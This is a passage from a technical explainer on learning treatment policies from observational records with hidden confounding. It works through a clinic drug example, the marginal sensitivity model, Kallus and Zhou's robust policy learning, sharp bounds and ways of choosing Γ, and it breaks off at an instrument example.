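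The same construction works for any set of records with overlap. It assumes that if everyone with the same recorded characteristics had received a given action, their outcomes would have had the same distribution as the recorded outcomes of those who did receive it. The resulting population has no hidden confounding and produces the same records. Records alone therefore cannot refute unconfoundedness, nor can they confirm it.

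New files from the same doctors do not help either, because they have the same bias. The clinic needs another source of evidence, such as asking the doctors what they look at before they prescribe.

### Confounders that push in opposite directions

In clinical data, sicker patients are often more likely to be treated, which is called *confounding by indication*. It makes treatments look worse than they are, so a learner that doesn't adjust for it tends to withhold useful ones.

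The *healthy-user effect* usually creates the opposite bias. People who take up a preventive treatment often also look after themselves in other ways, such as exercising or keeping their appointments. This effect is one common explanation for the benefits that observational studies wrongly credited to hormone therapy. Suppose the drug lowers everyone's chance of recovery by 10 points, and patients decide for themselves whether to take it. If 80% of mild cases but only 20% of severe ones do, then 60% of those who took it recover, against 40% of those who did not. The learner recommends treating everyone, again with a regret of 10 points.

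A decision maker's private knowledge can bias the estimates in either direction. In the earlier example, doctors chose patients who looked strong, which made the drug seem better than it is. When doctors instead save a drug for desperate cases, it seems worse than it is.

Doctors may also know something about how well the drug will work for a particular patient. Suppose half the patients have a trait that doctors can recognise but do not record. Without the drug, 50% of all patients recover. With the drug, 70% of patients with the trait recover, but only 20% of the others. The doctors treat 80% of patients with the trait and 20% of those without it, so 60% of treated patients recover, compared with 50% of untreated patients.

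The learner recommends treating everyone and predicts a 60% recovery rate, but the true rate under that policy is 45%. Under the doctors' decisions it was 55%. The best policy based only on the files is to treat no one, which gives 50%. In this clinic, any rule that ignores the trait does worse than the doctors, so even a learned policy with zero regret would leave patients worse off than the doctors' decisions did.

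Several of these biases may be present at once, so an analyst can know the direction of one without knowing the direction of the total. If confounding by indication lowers the apparent effect of a drug by 20 points and the healthy-user effect raises it by 15, the net bias is −5 points. If the hospital then starts recording severity, adjusting for it leaves only the +15, so the estimate is further from the truth even though the records have improved.

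### Negative controls and known effects

Some partial checks use outside knowledge about what a treatment cannot do. A negative control outcome is one that the suspected confounder affects but the treatment cannot. Flu vaccination, for example, cannot prevent many deaths in summer, when little flu circulates. If vaccinated people still die much less often in summer than other people with the same recorded characteristics, they were probably healthier to begin with. Similarly, if a treatment known to be useless seems to help, a likely reason is how people came to receive it.

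The clinic could check which patients had been hospitalized in the year before their visit. Suppose 60% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones had been. Then 52% of treated patients and 28% of untreated ones would have had an earlier stay. The drug cannot have affected these earlier stays, so a 24-point gap in a large sample shows that the two groups differed before treatment.

Such a gap is a warning, but it does not measure the bias. The bias in the drug's apparent effect is −30 points, and calculating that from the 24-point gap would require further assumptions. Adding earlier hospital stays to the recorded characteristics moves the apparent effect only from −20 points to about −17, because a hospital stay is only a rough sign of severity.

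A negative control can also miss serious confounding. Suppose doctors choose patients by a trait that affects only how well the drug works and is unrelated to earlier hospital stays. Treated and untreated patients will then have had equally many earlier stays, but the estimated value of treating everyone will still be 15 points too high.

Another check is to compare estimates with known effects. If a trial has established that the drug raises recovery by 10 points in patients under 60, an analysis of the clinic's files for those patients should find a similar effect. An estimate of −20 points would expose the confounding. Agreement in this group is weaker evidence that the estimates for older patients are sound, because the doctors may have selected those patients differently.

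### When a biased estimate still gives the right decision

Hidden confounding does not always lead to a bad policy. In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), Carlos Fernández-Loría and Foster Provost argue that a good decision doesn't require an accurate effect estimate, only one that falls on the right side of the threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile. An estimate of 40 points leads to the right choice when the true effect is 10, as long as both are above the threshold.

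In *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) work out when a large confounded dataset leads to better decisions than a small experiment. For people with the same recorded characteristics, let h be the true average effect, t the threshold and m = h − t the margin. The confounded estimate centres on h + c, where c is the confounding bias, and has standard error s₁. The experimental estimate centres on h and has standard error s₂.

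Suppose treatment is worthwhile, so m is positive, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance of wrongly withholding treatment is then Φ(−(m + c)/s₁) with the records and Φ(−m/s₂) with the experiment, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The records do better when (m + c)/s₁ exceeds m/s₂, which rearranges to

**−c/m < 1 − s₁/s₂**

The condition is the same when m is negative. If the bias pushes the estimate past the threshold, the left side is above 1 and the experiment is better however many records there are. If the bias pushes the estimate toward the threshold but not past it, the records are better when there are enough of them. If the bias pushes the estimate away from the threshold, the left side is negative and the records are better whenever they are at least as precise as the experiment.

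In the clinic with unrecorded severity, m is 10 points and the bias c is −30 points, so the left side is 3. The clinic would wrongly reject the drug about 15% of the time using a trial with 100 patients, and almost always using 1,000 confounded records. If the bias were −4 points, the left side would be 0.4, and using the records would lead to fewer wrong choices than using the trial once there were about 2.8 times as many records as trial patients. With 1,000 records, the clinic would then be wrong about 3% of the time.

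With unlimited data, a biased estimate leads to the wrong decision only if the bias is at least as large as the margin, the distance between the true effect and the threshold. The loss from a wrong decision equals that margin, so the average loss per person is at most the average size of the bias. Where true effects are close to the threshold, even a small bias causes many mistakes, but the loss from each is small.

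### Ranking people instead of estimating effects

Many organisations can treat only a fixed number of people, such as the tenth of customers who would respond most to an offer. They need to rank people correctly by treatment effect, but don't need to know whether each effect is above zero. Suppose a treatment helps one group by 10 points and harms another by 10, and confounding adds 30 points to both estimates, making them 40 and 20. A learner that treats everyone with a positive estimate would treat both groups, while a learner limited to one group would correctly choose the first.

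Real biases vary from person to person, but Fernández-Loría and Provost give conditions under which the ranking survives anyway. They suppose that people receive treatment when a hidden quantity U is above zero. U is the sum of a part that depends on recorded characteristics and symmetric random noise, as in the usual logit and probit models. Two further assumptions are that:

- the outcome without treatment and the effect of treatment both change linearly with U, at rates that are the same for everyone
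- recorded characteristics that raise U do not otherwise shift the effect in the opposite direction to U

Let r₀ be the rate at which the untreated outcome rises with U, r₁ the rate at which the effect does, and e(x) the propensity of treatment. A larger confounded estimate then means a larger true effect if, for everyone in the population,

r₀ · r₁ · (e(x) − 0.5) > 0

The 0.5 comes from how strongly selection into treatment depends on the noise. With normal noise, treated and untreated people with the same characteristics differ in U by an average of 1.6 standard deviations when the propensity is 50%, 1.95 when it is 90%, and 2.7 when it is 99%. The resulting bias therefore shrinks as the propensity rises to 50% and grows as it rises further. The condition ensures that the bias is larger for people with larger effects, so it widens the gaps between their estimated effects without changing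 their ranking.

An advertiser might meet the condition if it shows an ad to most people and favours those who would buy more anyway and also respond more to the ad. A hospital that treats the sickest patients has a negative r₀. If those patients also benefit most, the condition holds only if every kind of patient was more likely to go untreated than treated.

### The evidence from benchmark data

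Fernández-Loría and Provost tested the argument on data from a 2016 causal modelling competition. The data comprise 7,700 simulated datasets, 100 for each of 77 scenarios, and each dataset contains 4,802 people with 58 real characteristics. To create hidden confounding, they added the same amount to every treated person's outcome. The amount ranged from −100% of the average effect, which makes the treatment look useless on average, to +100%, which doubles its apparent effect. They then trained causal forests, which average many decision trees to estimate how effects vary, on either confounded or experimental data and assigned treatment to everyone with a positive estimated effect.

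When both kinds of data covered 4,000 people, the experiment failed to improve decisions in this many datasets:

| Confounding added | Datasets where the experiment did not help |
|---|---|
| −100% | 96 (1%) |
| −50% | 839 (11%) |
| None | 3,641 (47%) |
| +50% | 1,671 (22%) |
| +100% | 1,564 (20%) |

The confounded records did better against smaller experiments. Experiments also lose some benefit, because they assign treatment at random to people whom the existing model could have helped. Among the datasets where the choice depended on this loss, the median break-even ratio was about 30 with confounding of 50% in either direction. An experiment on 4,000 people would then be worthwhile only if the organisation had more than about 120,000 further decisions to make.

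These results may make confounded data look better than it would in practice, for two reasons. First, the benchmark adds the same bias for every treated person, which preserves the ranking of true effects, but real confounding may change that ranking. Second, the benchmark covers a narrow range of biases. In the clinic with unrecorded severity, the confounding is −300% of the drug's effect, three times the benchmark's worst case.

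### The advertising case

The 2025 article also includes a test on real outcomes from an experiment in which the advertising company Criteo randomly showed ads to about 85% of nearly 14 million users. The ads raised the share who visited the advertised website by 1.03 percentage points. Fernández-Loría and Provost took half the data and identified the characteristic that best predicted visits. They removed the 10% of treated users with the lowest values of it and the 10% of untreated users with the highest, then deleted the characteristic itself. The remaining data, on about 6.3 million users, looked much as if the company had aimed its ads at likely visitors and kept no record of how. The simple difference in visits between treated and untreated users rose to 4.08 points, about four times the true effect.

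A causal forest trained on these records still overestimated the average effect. Another, trained on 50,000 users from the experiment, estimated it more accurately. But the forest trained on confounded data was better at choosing whom to target, except when the budget covered only a small share of users. For a campaign aimed at the top 30%, larger experiments would not have improved the targeting enough to repay their cost.

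The result is good evidence that confounded records can be useful for targeting, but the conditions were favourable. The confounded forest had 126 times as much data as the model it was compared with. Other characteristics were correlated with the deleted one, so the forest could correct part of the bias. It was also used only to decide whom to target first. The estimated effect was much larger than the true effect, so it would have misled a firm that needed to know whether the campaign was worth its price.

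### Whether anyone can check the conditions without an experiment

In *Commentary on "Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same"*, McFowland (2022) accepts the distinction between estimating and deciding but doubts that organisations can exploit it, because in practice they generally cannot tell whether a bias reinforces the right decision or reverses it. A model that overestimates the treatment effect for some people will probably underestimate it for others, so it may help with one group and fail with another. Estimates from unconfounded data at least become reliable as the data grow.

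The inequality for m and c supports his objection. An analyst can estimate both standard errors, but m and c depend on the true effect, which the confounded records do not provide.

McFowland also raises a concern about fairness. Small differences near a threshold can lead a firm to advertise a high-interest loan to everyone in a minority group and to nobody else. Confounding can have the same result if it inflates the estimates for one group more than for another, even when their true effects are equal.

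For organisations that cannot run an experiment, Fernández-Loría and Provost later proposed four checks of the ranking conditions:

1. See whether the estimated propensities are all above 50% or all below it.
2. Correlate the propensities with the estimated effects and with the predicted outcomes without treatment, and take the signs of the correlations as the signs of r₁ and r₀.
3. See whether the signs and the propensities satisfy the inequality.
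4. Look for characteristics that are related to the propensities and the estimated effects in contradictory ways.

The advertising data passed the check. The propensities ranged from 82% to 100%, and the two correlations were 0.76 and 0.75. Only one characteristic did not fit the pattern, with correlations close to zero.

Fernández-Loría and Provost stress that passing the checks guarantees nothing and that the checks are meant to identify models nobody should trust. The second step assumes that hidden confounding has the same direction as recorded confounding, and it uses effect estimates that are themselves confounded.

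A small example shows how a model can pass all four checks and still rank people wrongly. Suppose the records contain two groups of patients:

| Group | Propensity | Recovery, treated | Recovery, untreated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
| B | 0.8 | 40% | 30% | +10 points |

Both propensities are above 50%, and group A has the higher propensity, the larger apparent effect and the better outcomes without treatment, so every check passes. But the treatment may do nothing in group A, if the patients who received it were stronger and 60% of them would have recovered anyway. If group B has no hidden confounding, the treatment does help there, and a clinic with a limited supply would give it to the wrong group. The clinic could not detect this error from its records, which would be identical if the apparent effects were real.

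Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that a confounded model that passes is better than no model. That is reasonable for an advertiser, whose mistakes cost about a cent each, but much less so for a clinic whose treatment may harm people. Christoph Kern and colleagues take a stricter view of automated decisions in general. According to LMU's *New Publication in Nature Computational Science* (2025), they argue that reliable systems require identifiability, meaning that the effect of an intervention can be expressed in terms of the available data.

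Even a small experiment can settle some of these questions. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (Fernández-Loría, Hou and Loría, 2026) studies organisations that rank people by what would happen without treatment, such as how likely a customer is to leave. In its model, treatment has the largest effect on people whose outcome is uncertain, so one simple rule is to prioritise those whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.

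A ranking scores 0% if it does no better than random targeting and 100% if it is the best possible order. In one simulated population, the simple rule scored 88%, and an experiment that treated 150 people raised this to 99%. With a much stronger treatment, the same rule did slightly worse than random targeting, and no one could have detected this from the predictions alone. The small experiment is enough only when people with the same prediction respond alike to treatment. When they did not, the ranking it produced scored 50%, and estimating each group's effect separately became the better method at about 1,600 treated people.

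How much an experiment adds also depends on how many people the organisation can treat. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that estimated effects improved the choice of the top 1% with only a few thousand treated users, but did not detectably improve the choice of the top half even with 8.3 million.

Predictions of what happens without treatment can also be confounded if they are based on people whom someone decided not to treat. In the clinic with unrecorded severity, 70% of untreated patients recovered, but only 55% of all patients would have recovered without the drug. Data from the untreated group of a trial would avoid that bias, and so would records from before the drug existed if the patients have not changed since.

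## Bounding hidden confounding and learning a policy that withstands it

An analyst cannot determine the strength of hidden confounding from observational data, but can calculate the range of values each policy could have for any assumed strength. Statisticians call this partial identification. The analyst also needs a rule for choosing between policies whose ranges overlap.

### Bounds without assumptions

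The widest such ranges, named after the economist Charles Manski, keep the recorded outcomes and let every unseen outcome take any possible value. In the clinic with unrecorded severity, half the patients got the drug, and 50% of them recovered, compared with 70% of the others. If the clinic treated everyone, the half already treated would contribute 0.5 × 50% = 25 points to the recovery rate. The other half's outcomes on the drug are unknown and could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, so the recovery rate would lie between 25% and 75%. The same reasoning gives 35% to 85% for treating no one, so the drug's average effect lies between −60 and +40 points.

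These ranges contain the true values, 65% and 55%, but they do not settle which policy is better. For a yes/no outcome they never can. Let p be the share of patients treated, and m₁ and m₀ the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients. The limits on the average effect are

−p(1 − m₁) − (1 − p)m₀ and p·m₁ + (1 − p)(1 − m₀)

The limits are always 100 points apart, and the range between them always includes zero. Recording more characteristics doesn't help, because the same formula applies within every group of similar patients. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call decisions based on such bounds highly conservative, because the bounds don't use what the records show about how past decisions depended on recorded characteristics.

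### A limit on the strength of confounding

To get a narrower range, the analyst has to assume a limit on hidden confounding. The most common choice in policy learning is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It compares two propensities for the same person and action. The nominal propensity e depends only on recorded characteristics, so the analyst can estimate it. The true propensity e* also depends on the hidden confounders. The model assumes that for everyone

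1/Γ ≤ [e*/(1 − e*)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Γ

With Γ = 2, hidden confounders can at most double or halve the odds that a person received the action. Γ = 1 means unconfoundedness, and an infinite Γ gives Manski's bounds. In the clinic, the nominal propensity is 0.5 for everyone, or odds of 1. The doctors treated 80% of severe patients (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4), so the true Γ is 4.

The correct IPW weight for a record is 1/e*, and rearranging the inequality gives its range:

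1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ ≤ 1/e* ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

The leading 1 represents the patient, whose outcome is known. The rest of the weight is the number of other people the patient stands in for, and hidden confounding affects only that part. With Γ = 2 and a nominal propensity of 0.5, the weight lies between 1.5 and 3. With a propensity of 0.1, it lies between 5.5 and 19, so the range is much wider when overlap is poor.

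The weights must also add up, because the treated patients together represent the whole population. Take 100 patients from the clinic. Fifty got the drug, 25 of whom recovered and 25 did not. The recovery rate under treating everyone is highest when the 25 who did not recover have the smallest possible weight, 1 + 1/Γ. They then represent 25 + 25/Γ patients, and everyone else recovers:

treating everyone: at most 75 − 25/Γ percent recover

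Of the 50 untreated patients, 15 did not recover. The recovery rate under treating no one is lowest when those 15 have the largest possible weight, 1 + Γ:

treating no one: at least 85 − 15Γ percent recover

The limit 85 − 15Γ holds up to Γ = 7/3. Beyond that, the recovered patients reach their own smallest weight, and the limit becomes 35 + 35/Γ. It meets the other limit, 75 − 25/Γ, when 75 − 25/Γ = 85 − 15Γ, which simplifies to 3Γ² − 2Γ − 5 = 0. The positive solution is Γ = 5/3, where both limits are 60%.

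| Γ | Treating everyone | Treating no one | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | −20 points |
| 5/3 | 40% to 60% | 60% to 76% | −36 to 0 |
| 2 | 37.5% to 62.5% | 55% to 77.5% | −40 to +7.5 |
| 4 | 31% to 69% | 44% to 81% | −50 to +25 |
| No limit | 25% to 75% | 35% to 85% | −60 to +40 |

Treating no one is therefore certain to be the better choice only if Γ is below 5/3. At 5/3, the drug might have no effect. Suppose 60% of patients would recover and 40% would not, whether or not they took the drug. If the doctors treated 42% of those who would recover and 62.5% of those who would not, the files would look exactly as they do.

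With the true value, Γ = 4, the range contains the drug's actual effect of +10 points, but it also contains −50. Knowing Γ would therefore stop the clinic from concluding that the drug is harmful, but it wouldn't show that the drug works. The range is this wide partly because the model limits only how strongly hidden confounders affect treatment. Under the model, they could determine the outcome completely, whereas severity in this clinic changes the chance of recovery by only 50 points.

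### Improving on a baseline policy

Kallus and Zhou used these ranges to build a learning method, the journal version of which appeared in 2021. The learner starts from a baseline policy, usually the current standard of care, and departs from it only if the change is an improvement under every pattern of confounding that Γ allows. Kallus and Zhou measure outcomes as losses, so their learner minimises the worst-case regret against the baseline, which is equivalent to maximising the worst-case gain when outcomes are measured as benefits.

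1. Estimate the nominal propensities, choose Γ, and compute the range of weights for every record.
2. For a candidate policy π and baseline π₀, give each record the score r = (π − π₀) · Y, where π and π₀ are the probabilities with which the two policies take the recorded action. Records for which the policies agree score zero.
3. For each action, find the weights within their ranges that make the weighted average score Σwr/Σw as low as possible. The sum of these averages over the actions is the policy's worst-case gain.
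4. Adjust the policy to raise its worst-case gain, and repeat.

In the third step, raising a record's weight moves the average toward that record's score, so in the worst case every record that scores below the average has its largest allowed weight and every record above it has its smallest. The program therefore solves this step by sorting the records by score and moving a cut-off along the list until the average stops falling.

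The fourth step is harder. For policies with adjustable coefficients, the program holds the worst-case weights fixed, moves the coefficients slightly in the direction that improves the gain, and recomputes the weights. This search can get stuck at a poor policy, so the program runs it from several starting points. If no policy has a positive worst-case gain, the learner returns the baseline.

Suppose the clinic currently treats everyone, sets Γ to 2 and considers treating no one. All weights lie between 1.5 and 3. In the worst case, treated patients have weight 3 if they recovered and 1.5 if they did not, so treating everyone has a recovery rate of 67%. The weights are reversed for untreated patients, so treating no one has a recovery rate of 54%. The worst-case gain from switching is −13 percentage points, so the clinic correctly keeps treating everyone.

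The safety guarantee holds if Γ is large enough that the search includes the true weights. The true gain then cannot be lower than the worst-case gain, apart from sampling error. The baseline has a gain of zero, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with high probability, the chosen policy is worse than the baseline by at most a term of order √(1/n)/ν, where n is the number of records and ν is the smallest true propensity. They assume bounded outcomes and a policy class of limited flexibility. Errors in the estimated propensities add another term to the bound.

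The guarantee applies to the population average, so individual patients may still be worse off. It also fails if Γ is too small. With Γ below about 1.5, the same clinic would switch from treating everyone to treating no one, and the recovery rate would fall by 10 points.

### The Women's Health Initiative study

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, a well-known case of conflict between observational and experimental evidence. Early observational studies suggested that the therapy protects women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative, a US research programme, then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. The observational study showed 40–50% less heart disease among women on the therapy. In the trial, heart disease was so much more frequent among women on hormones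 that the researchers stopped that arm early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%.

The most common explanation is the healthy-user effect, since the data did not record exercise or diet. Confounding by indication may have biased the estimates in the opposite direction, since women with worse menopausal symptoms were more likely to get a prescription. Age may also matter, because hormones may slow the early stages of artery disease but worsen it once plaques have formed, and the trial included few younger women. A policy that treats only some women could therefore be better than treating all or none.

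Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 observational records and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial, which assigned hormone therapy at random. The baseline was to treat no one. The outcome, for which lower values were better, was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus they added for each treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. They varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 points, and each value defined a separate learning problem.

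| Bonus for treatment | Policies assuming no hidden confounding | Robust policies |
|---|---|---|
| Small (near 0.5) | Worse than treating no one | About the same as treating no one |
| Medium (about 0.7 to 1) | Worse than treating no one | Better than treating no one for moderate Γ |
| Large (about 1 to 1.5) | Better than treating no one | Worse than the standard policies, because they treat too few women |

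With a bonus of 0.93, for example, the robust policies beat the baseline for some values of Γ, while two standard methods, based on IPW and on causal forest effect estimates, did harm. In the medium range, the robust policies tended to treat younger women, which agrees with the medical explanation.

This is better evidence than a pure simulation, because the confounding was real and the trial provided an independent check. But the study did not test whether the method would have avoided the historical mistake, because that mistake concerned heart disease and the study used a different outcome. The differences at stake were also small, since the treatment went from almost always harmful to almost always helpful when the bonus rose by one point of blood pressure. Finally, the trial was needed to show which bonuses and values of Γ favoured the robust method, so an analyst with only the observational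 records would not have known which row of the table applied.

### Sharper bounds and more efficient estimates

A bound is sharp if no narrower one is valid under the same assumptions. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bounds Kallus and Zhou describe as sharp are too wide. In the clinic example with Γ = 4, the sorting method gives 20% as the lowest possible recovery rate if everyone were treated, while the sharp limit is 31%. The 20% figure must be too low because 25% of all patients took the drug and recovered, so no confounding could bring the rate below 25%.

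The error comes from dividing by the total weight. In the worst case, treated patients who recovered have a weight of 1.25 and those who did not have a weight of 5, which averages 3.1. The true average is 2, because half the patients were treated. Dividing by the total scales the weights back to an average of 2, but each recovered patient then counts for only 0.8 of a person, when every patient should count for at least one. The weights should also add up correctly within every type of patient, as defined by recorded characteristics, but the method requires this only for the population as a whole. The worst case can therefore give old patients more weight than their known share of the population.

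For continuous outcomes, the sharp bounds have a simple form. Among people with the same characteristics and action, the upper bound gives the largest weight to those with the highest outcomes, who make up a share 1/(1 + Γ) of the group, and the smallest weight to the rest. With Γ = 4, the top fifth get the largest weight. The part of each person's weight that represents other people is multiplied by 4 in the top fifth and by 1/4 in the rest, so the average multiplier is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, as required. The analyst only has to estimate the outcome level that separates the top fifth from the rest, and doesn't need to search for the worst weights.

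Estimating that level and the propensities introduces errors. Jin, Xu and colleagues add corrections like those in the doubly robust estimator, so small errors in the fitted models have almost no effect on the bounds. These errors need to shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4), which allows flexible machine learning, whereas Kallus and Zhou's method needs propensity errors to shrink at the rate n^(−1/2) to keep its regret bound. After the correction, every record has a score for each action, and ordinary software for learning decision trees can learn a policy from these scores.

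Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derived a similar estimator for any finite number of actions. They compared it with other methods on simulated data with two actions, averaging over ten runs. Both robust methods used the true Γ. The table gives each learned policy's gain over choosing actions at random:

| True Γ | IPW | Doubly robust | Kallus and Zhou | Sharp and efficient |
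|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Under mild confounding, guarding against it did more harm than good. Under stronger confounding, the sharp estimator did much better than the rest. The comparison with Kallus and Zhou also reflects how their method treats its baseline, not just how well it estimates. Their method departs from the baseline only when an improvement is certain, and gains in this test were measured against a random policy. A method that keeps its baseline under strong confounding will therefore score close to zero by design.

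Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, in which patients received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create confounding, they removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then deleted the blood pressure variable. The sharp method found the best policy of the methods compared, with Γ set to 24. If the four groups were equally large and blood pressure split each in half, this confounding would have a Γ of only about 2. The method's success at 24 therefore can't come from guarding against the right amount of confounding, and nobody could have chosen that value without the trial's results.

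### Worst-case value, worst-case gain and regret

When ranges overlap, the choice depends on what the analyst wants to protect against. One rule chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. Another chooses the one with the largest worst-case gain over a baseline. A third minimises the worst-case regret, the most that a policy could lose compared with the best policy in the class. In the clinic with Γ = 4, they give the following answers:

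| Decision rule | Choice | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case value | Treat no one | 55% |
| Largest worst-case gain over treating no one | Treat no one | 55% |
| Largest worst-case gain over treating everyone | Treat everyone | 65% |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Treat a random third of patients | 58% |
| Highest worst-case value, with the doctors' own decisions as an option | Leave the decision to the doctors | 60% |

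The same records and the same Γ support four different choices. Jin, Xu and colleagues prove that, when the policy class is unrestricted, the gain rule follows the baseline wherever the range of the effect includes zero. In the clinic that range is −50 to +25 points, so the rule always follows the baseline. It guarantees no harm only relative to that baseline. If the doctors currently decide for themselves but the analyst uses treating no one as the baseline, the learner can lower the recovery rate from 60% to 55% without breaking its guarantee.

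Under the regret rule, the clinic chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Treating everyone could lose 50 points and treating no one could lose 25, but treating a random third could lose at most 17, whether the treatment helps or harms. If the clinic cannot randomise, it treats no one.

A policy's worst-case value depends heavily on what past decision-makers usually did. With no limit on confounding, the rule of choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value compares the 250 patients per 1,000 who took the drug and recovered with the 350 who recovered without it, and recommends treating no one. If the doctors had treated 70% of patients and each group's recovery rate had stayed the same, the numbers would have been 350 and 210, and the rule would have recommended treating everyone.

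Maximising worst-case value is not equivalent to maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline, as the table shows, although Hess and colleagues describe them as equivalent. The two rules agree under their bound on the gain, which subtracts the baseline's best possible value from the new policy's worst possible value, because the baseline's best value is the same for every new policy. But the two values may not be able to occur together. In the clinic, this bound would allow a loss of 37.5 points from replacing the policy of treating no one with itself.

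In simulations by Jin, Xu and colleagues with a true Γ of about 4.5, a standard learner treated 95% of people. The robust rules treated fewer people as the assumed Γ rose, and the number fell fastest under the method of Kallus and Zhou. The rule that maximises worst-case gain over no treatment led to better outcomes than the rule that maximises worst-case value when the assumed Γ was below the true one, and to worse outcomes when it was above. The gain rule did best with an assumed Γ of about 2.7, well below the true value. Setting Γ to its true value protects against the worst case, and the actual population is seldom that bad.

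They also reanalysed the US job training study described earlier, using 9,223 applicants. About 23% did not follow their random assignment, so hidden factors such as motivation may have influenced who took part. They subtracted a cost of $1,216 from earnings for each person trained. Under the assumption of no hidden confounding, the best simple rule assigned training to nearly everyone. With Γ = 1.5, the gain rule assigned it to almost no one. With Γ = 2, the worst-case value rule assigned it to people with at least 10.5 years of schooling and previous earnings below $35,144. When the policy could also leave the choice to the applicants, it did so for 98.5% of them at Γ = 1.5. The value of leaving them the choice is the average recorded outcome, which is known without assumptions, so this option becomes attractive as soon as the others are uncertain.

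### Choosing Γ

To choose Γ, analysts often drop one recorded characteristic at a time from the propensity model and see how much each person's odds of treatment change. If dropping age changes the odds by a factor of up to 2, Γ = 2 protects against a hidden confounder that affects treatment as strongly as age does.

In the hormone study, dropping most characteristics changed the odds by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, though age mattered much more. Kallus and Zhou concluded that, if no hidden confounder was as informative as age, protection up to about Γ = 1.2 would be enough. (A factor of 0.8 actually needs Γ = 1.25.)

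They also propose a calibration plot, which shows what happens if the chosen Γ is wrong. The analyst learns one policy for each of several values of Γ, then computes each policy's worst-case gain under weaker and stronger confounding than it was designed for. In the hormone study, a policy learned with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy learned with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker. The plot helps the analyst choose a policy, but the analyst must first decide which strengths of confounding are plausible.

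Comparison with recorded characteristics can be badly misleading. Suppose the clinic adds the earlier hospital stays from the negative-control example to its recorded characteristics. Doctors gave the drug to 65% of patients with an earlier stay and 40% of those without one, and dropping this characteristic changes the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 1.9. But among patients with an earlier stay, the nominal odds are 0.65/0.35 = 1.86 and the true odds for the mild cases are 1/4, so the true Γ is 7.4. It was 4 before the clinic added the characteristic, even though adding it slightly reduced the bias. The comparison would still have been useful here, because treating no one is no longer certain to be the right choice once Γ reaches 1.4 for patients with an earlier stay and 1.7 for the others. A clinic that used 1.9 would have learned that it could not tell from its records whether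 to treat either group.

Γ also depends on the details of the comparison. Jin, Xu and colleagues used records of 3,826 children to decide whether each child should attend Head Start (a US preschool programme for poor families), another preschool or none. Dropping family income changed the estimated odds of enrolment by a factor of 3.6 for the child at the 95th percentile, so they set Γ to 3.6. The next largest factor, for the mother's test score, was 2.6, and the other ten were between 1.5 and 2. The child's sex probably has little to do with enrolment, yet its factor was 1.5, so some of these factors may be mostly noise in the estimated propensities. A different percentile, or data without family income, would have given a different Γ.

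With Γ = 1, the learned policy assigned no children to Head Start. With Γ = 3.6, it assigned 7.6% of them, who came from poorer families and had mothers with low test scores. Jin, Xu and colleagues point out that this fits the programme's mission. That makes the policy easier to defend but isn't evidence that these children would benefit, and the study had no trial data to check whether they would.

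For the job training data, Jin, Xu and colleagues could instead compare the model's bounds with bounds based on the random offers of training. They chose the smallest Γ at which the model's lower limit was at or below the offer-based lower limit for 80% of people. This gave 2.5 for the gain rule and 4.5 for the worst-case value rule, although the confounding in the records was the same for both. At Γ = 2.5 and above, the worst-case value rule assigned training to only about 5% of applicants. They considered that too few to be useful, and they display policies only up to Γ = 2.

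Γ also has to limit the confounding for every person, so a few exceptions can make it meaningless. If doctors never give the drug to patients with a certain allergy and the files don't mention allergies, the true propensity for those patients is zero and no finite Γ is large enough. Kallus and Zhou offer a variant that also limits the average change in the weights. It suits cases where strong confounding affects only a few people, but it requires a second number that can't be estimated from the data, and it still needs a finite Γ for everyone.

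Reporting the Γ at which the decision would change is often more useful than defending a single value. In the original clinic, that Γ is 5/3. The clinic can then ask its doctors whether anything missing from the files could have raised the odds of treatment by two thirds. Since they prescribed mainly by severity, they would say yes, and the clinic would know not to stop using the drug based on these records.

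## Using instruments, proxies or trial data when confounders are unrecorded

The clinic that did not record severity could not tell from sensitivity bounds whether its drug works. Its doctors treated 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. The drug raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, but in the clinic's files it seems to lower it by 20 points. Outside information can sometimes correct this error. The clinic may have rough signs of severity, a small trial, or knowledge of something that changed who got the drug for reasons unrelated to severity. Each source requires new assumptions and has its own overlap condition.

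### Instruments

Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty. The first treats 90% of severe patients and 30% of mild ones, and the second treats 70% and 10%. Each doctor sees half the patients, with the same mix of severity.

| Doctor on duty | Treated | Recovered | Treated and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 61% | 31.5% |
| Second | 40% | 59% | 18.5% |

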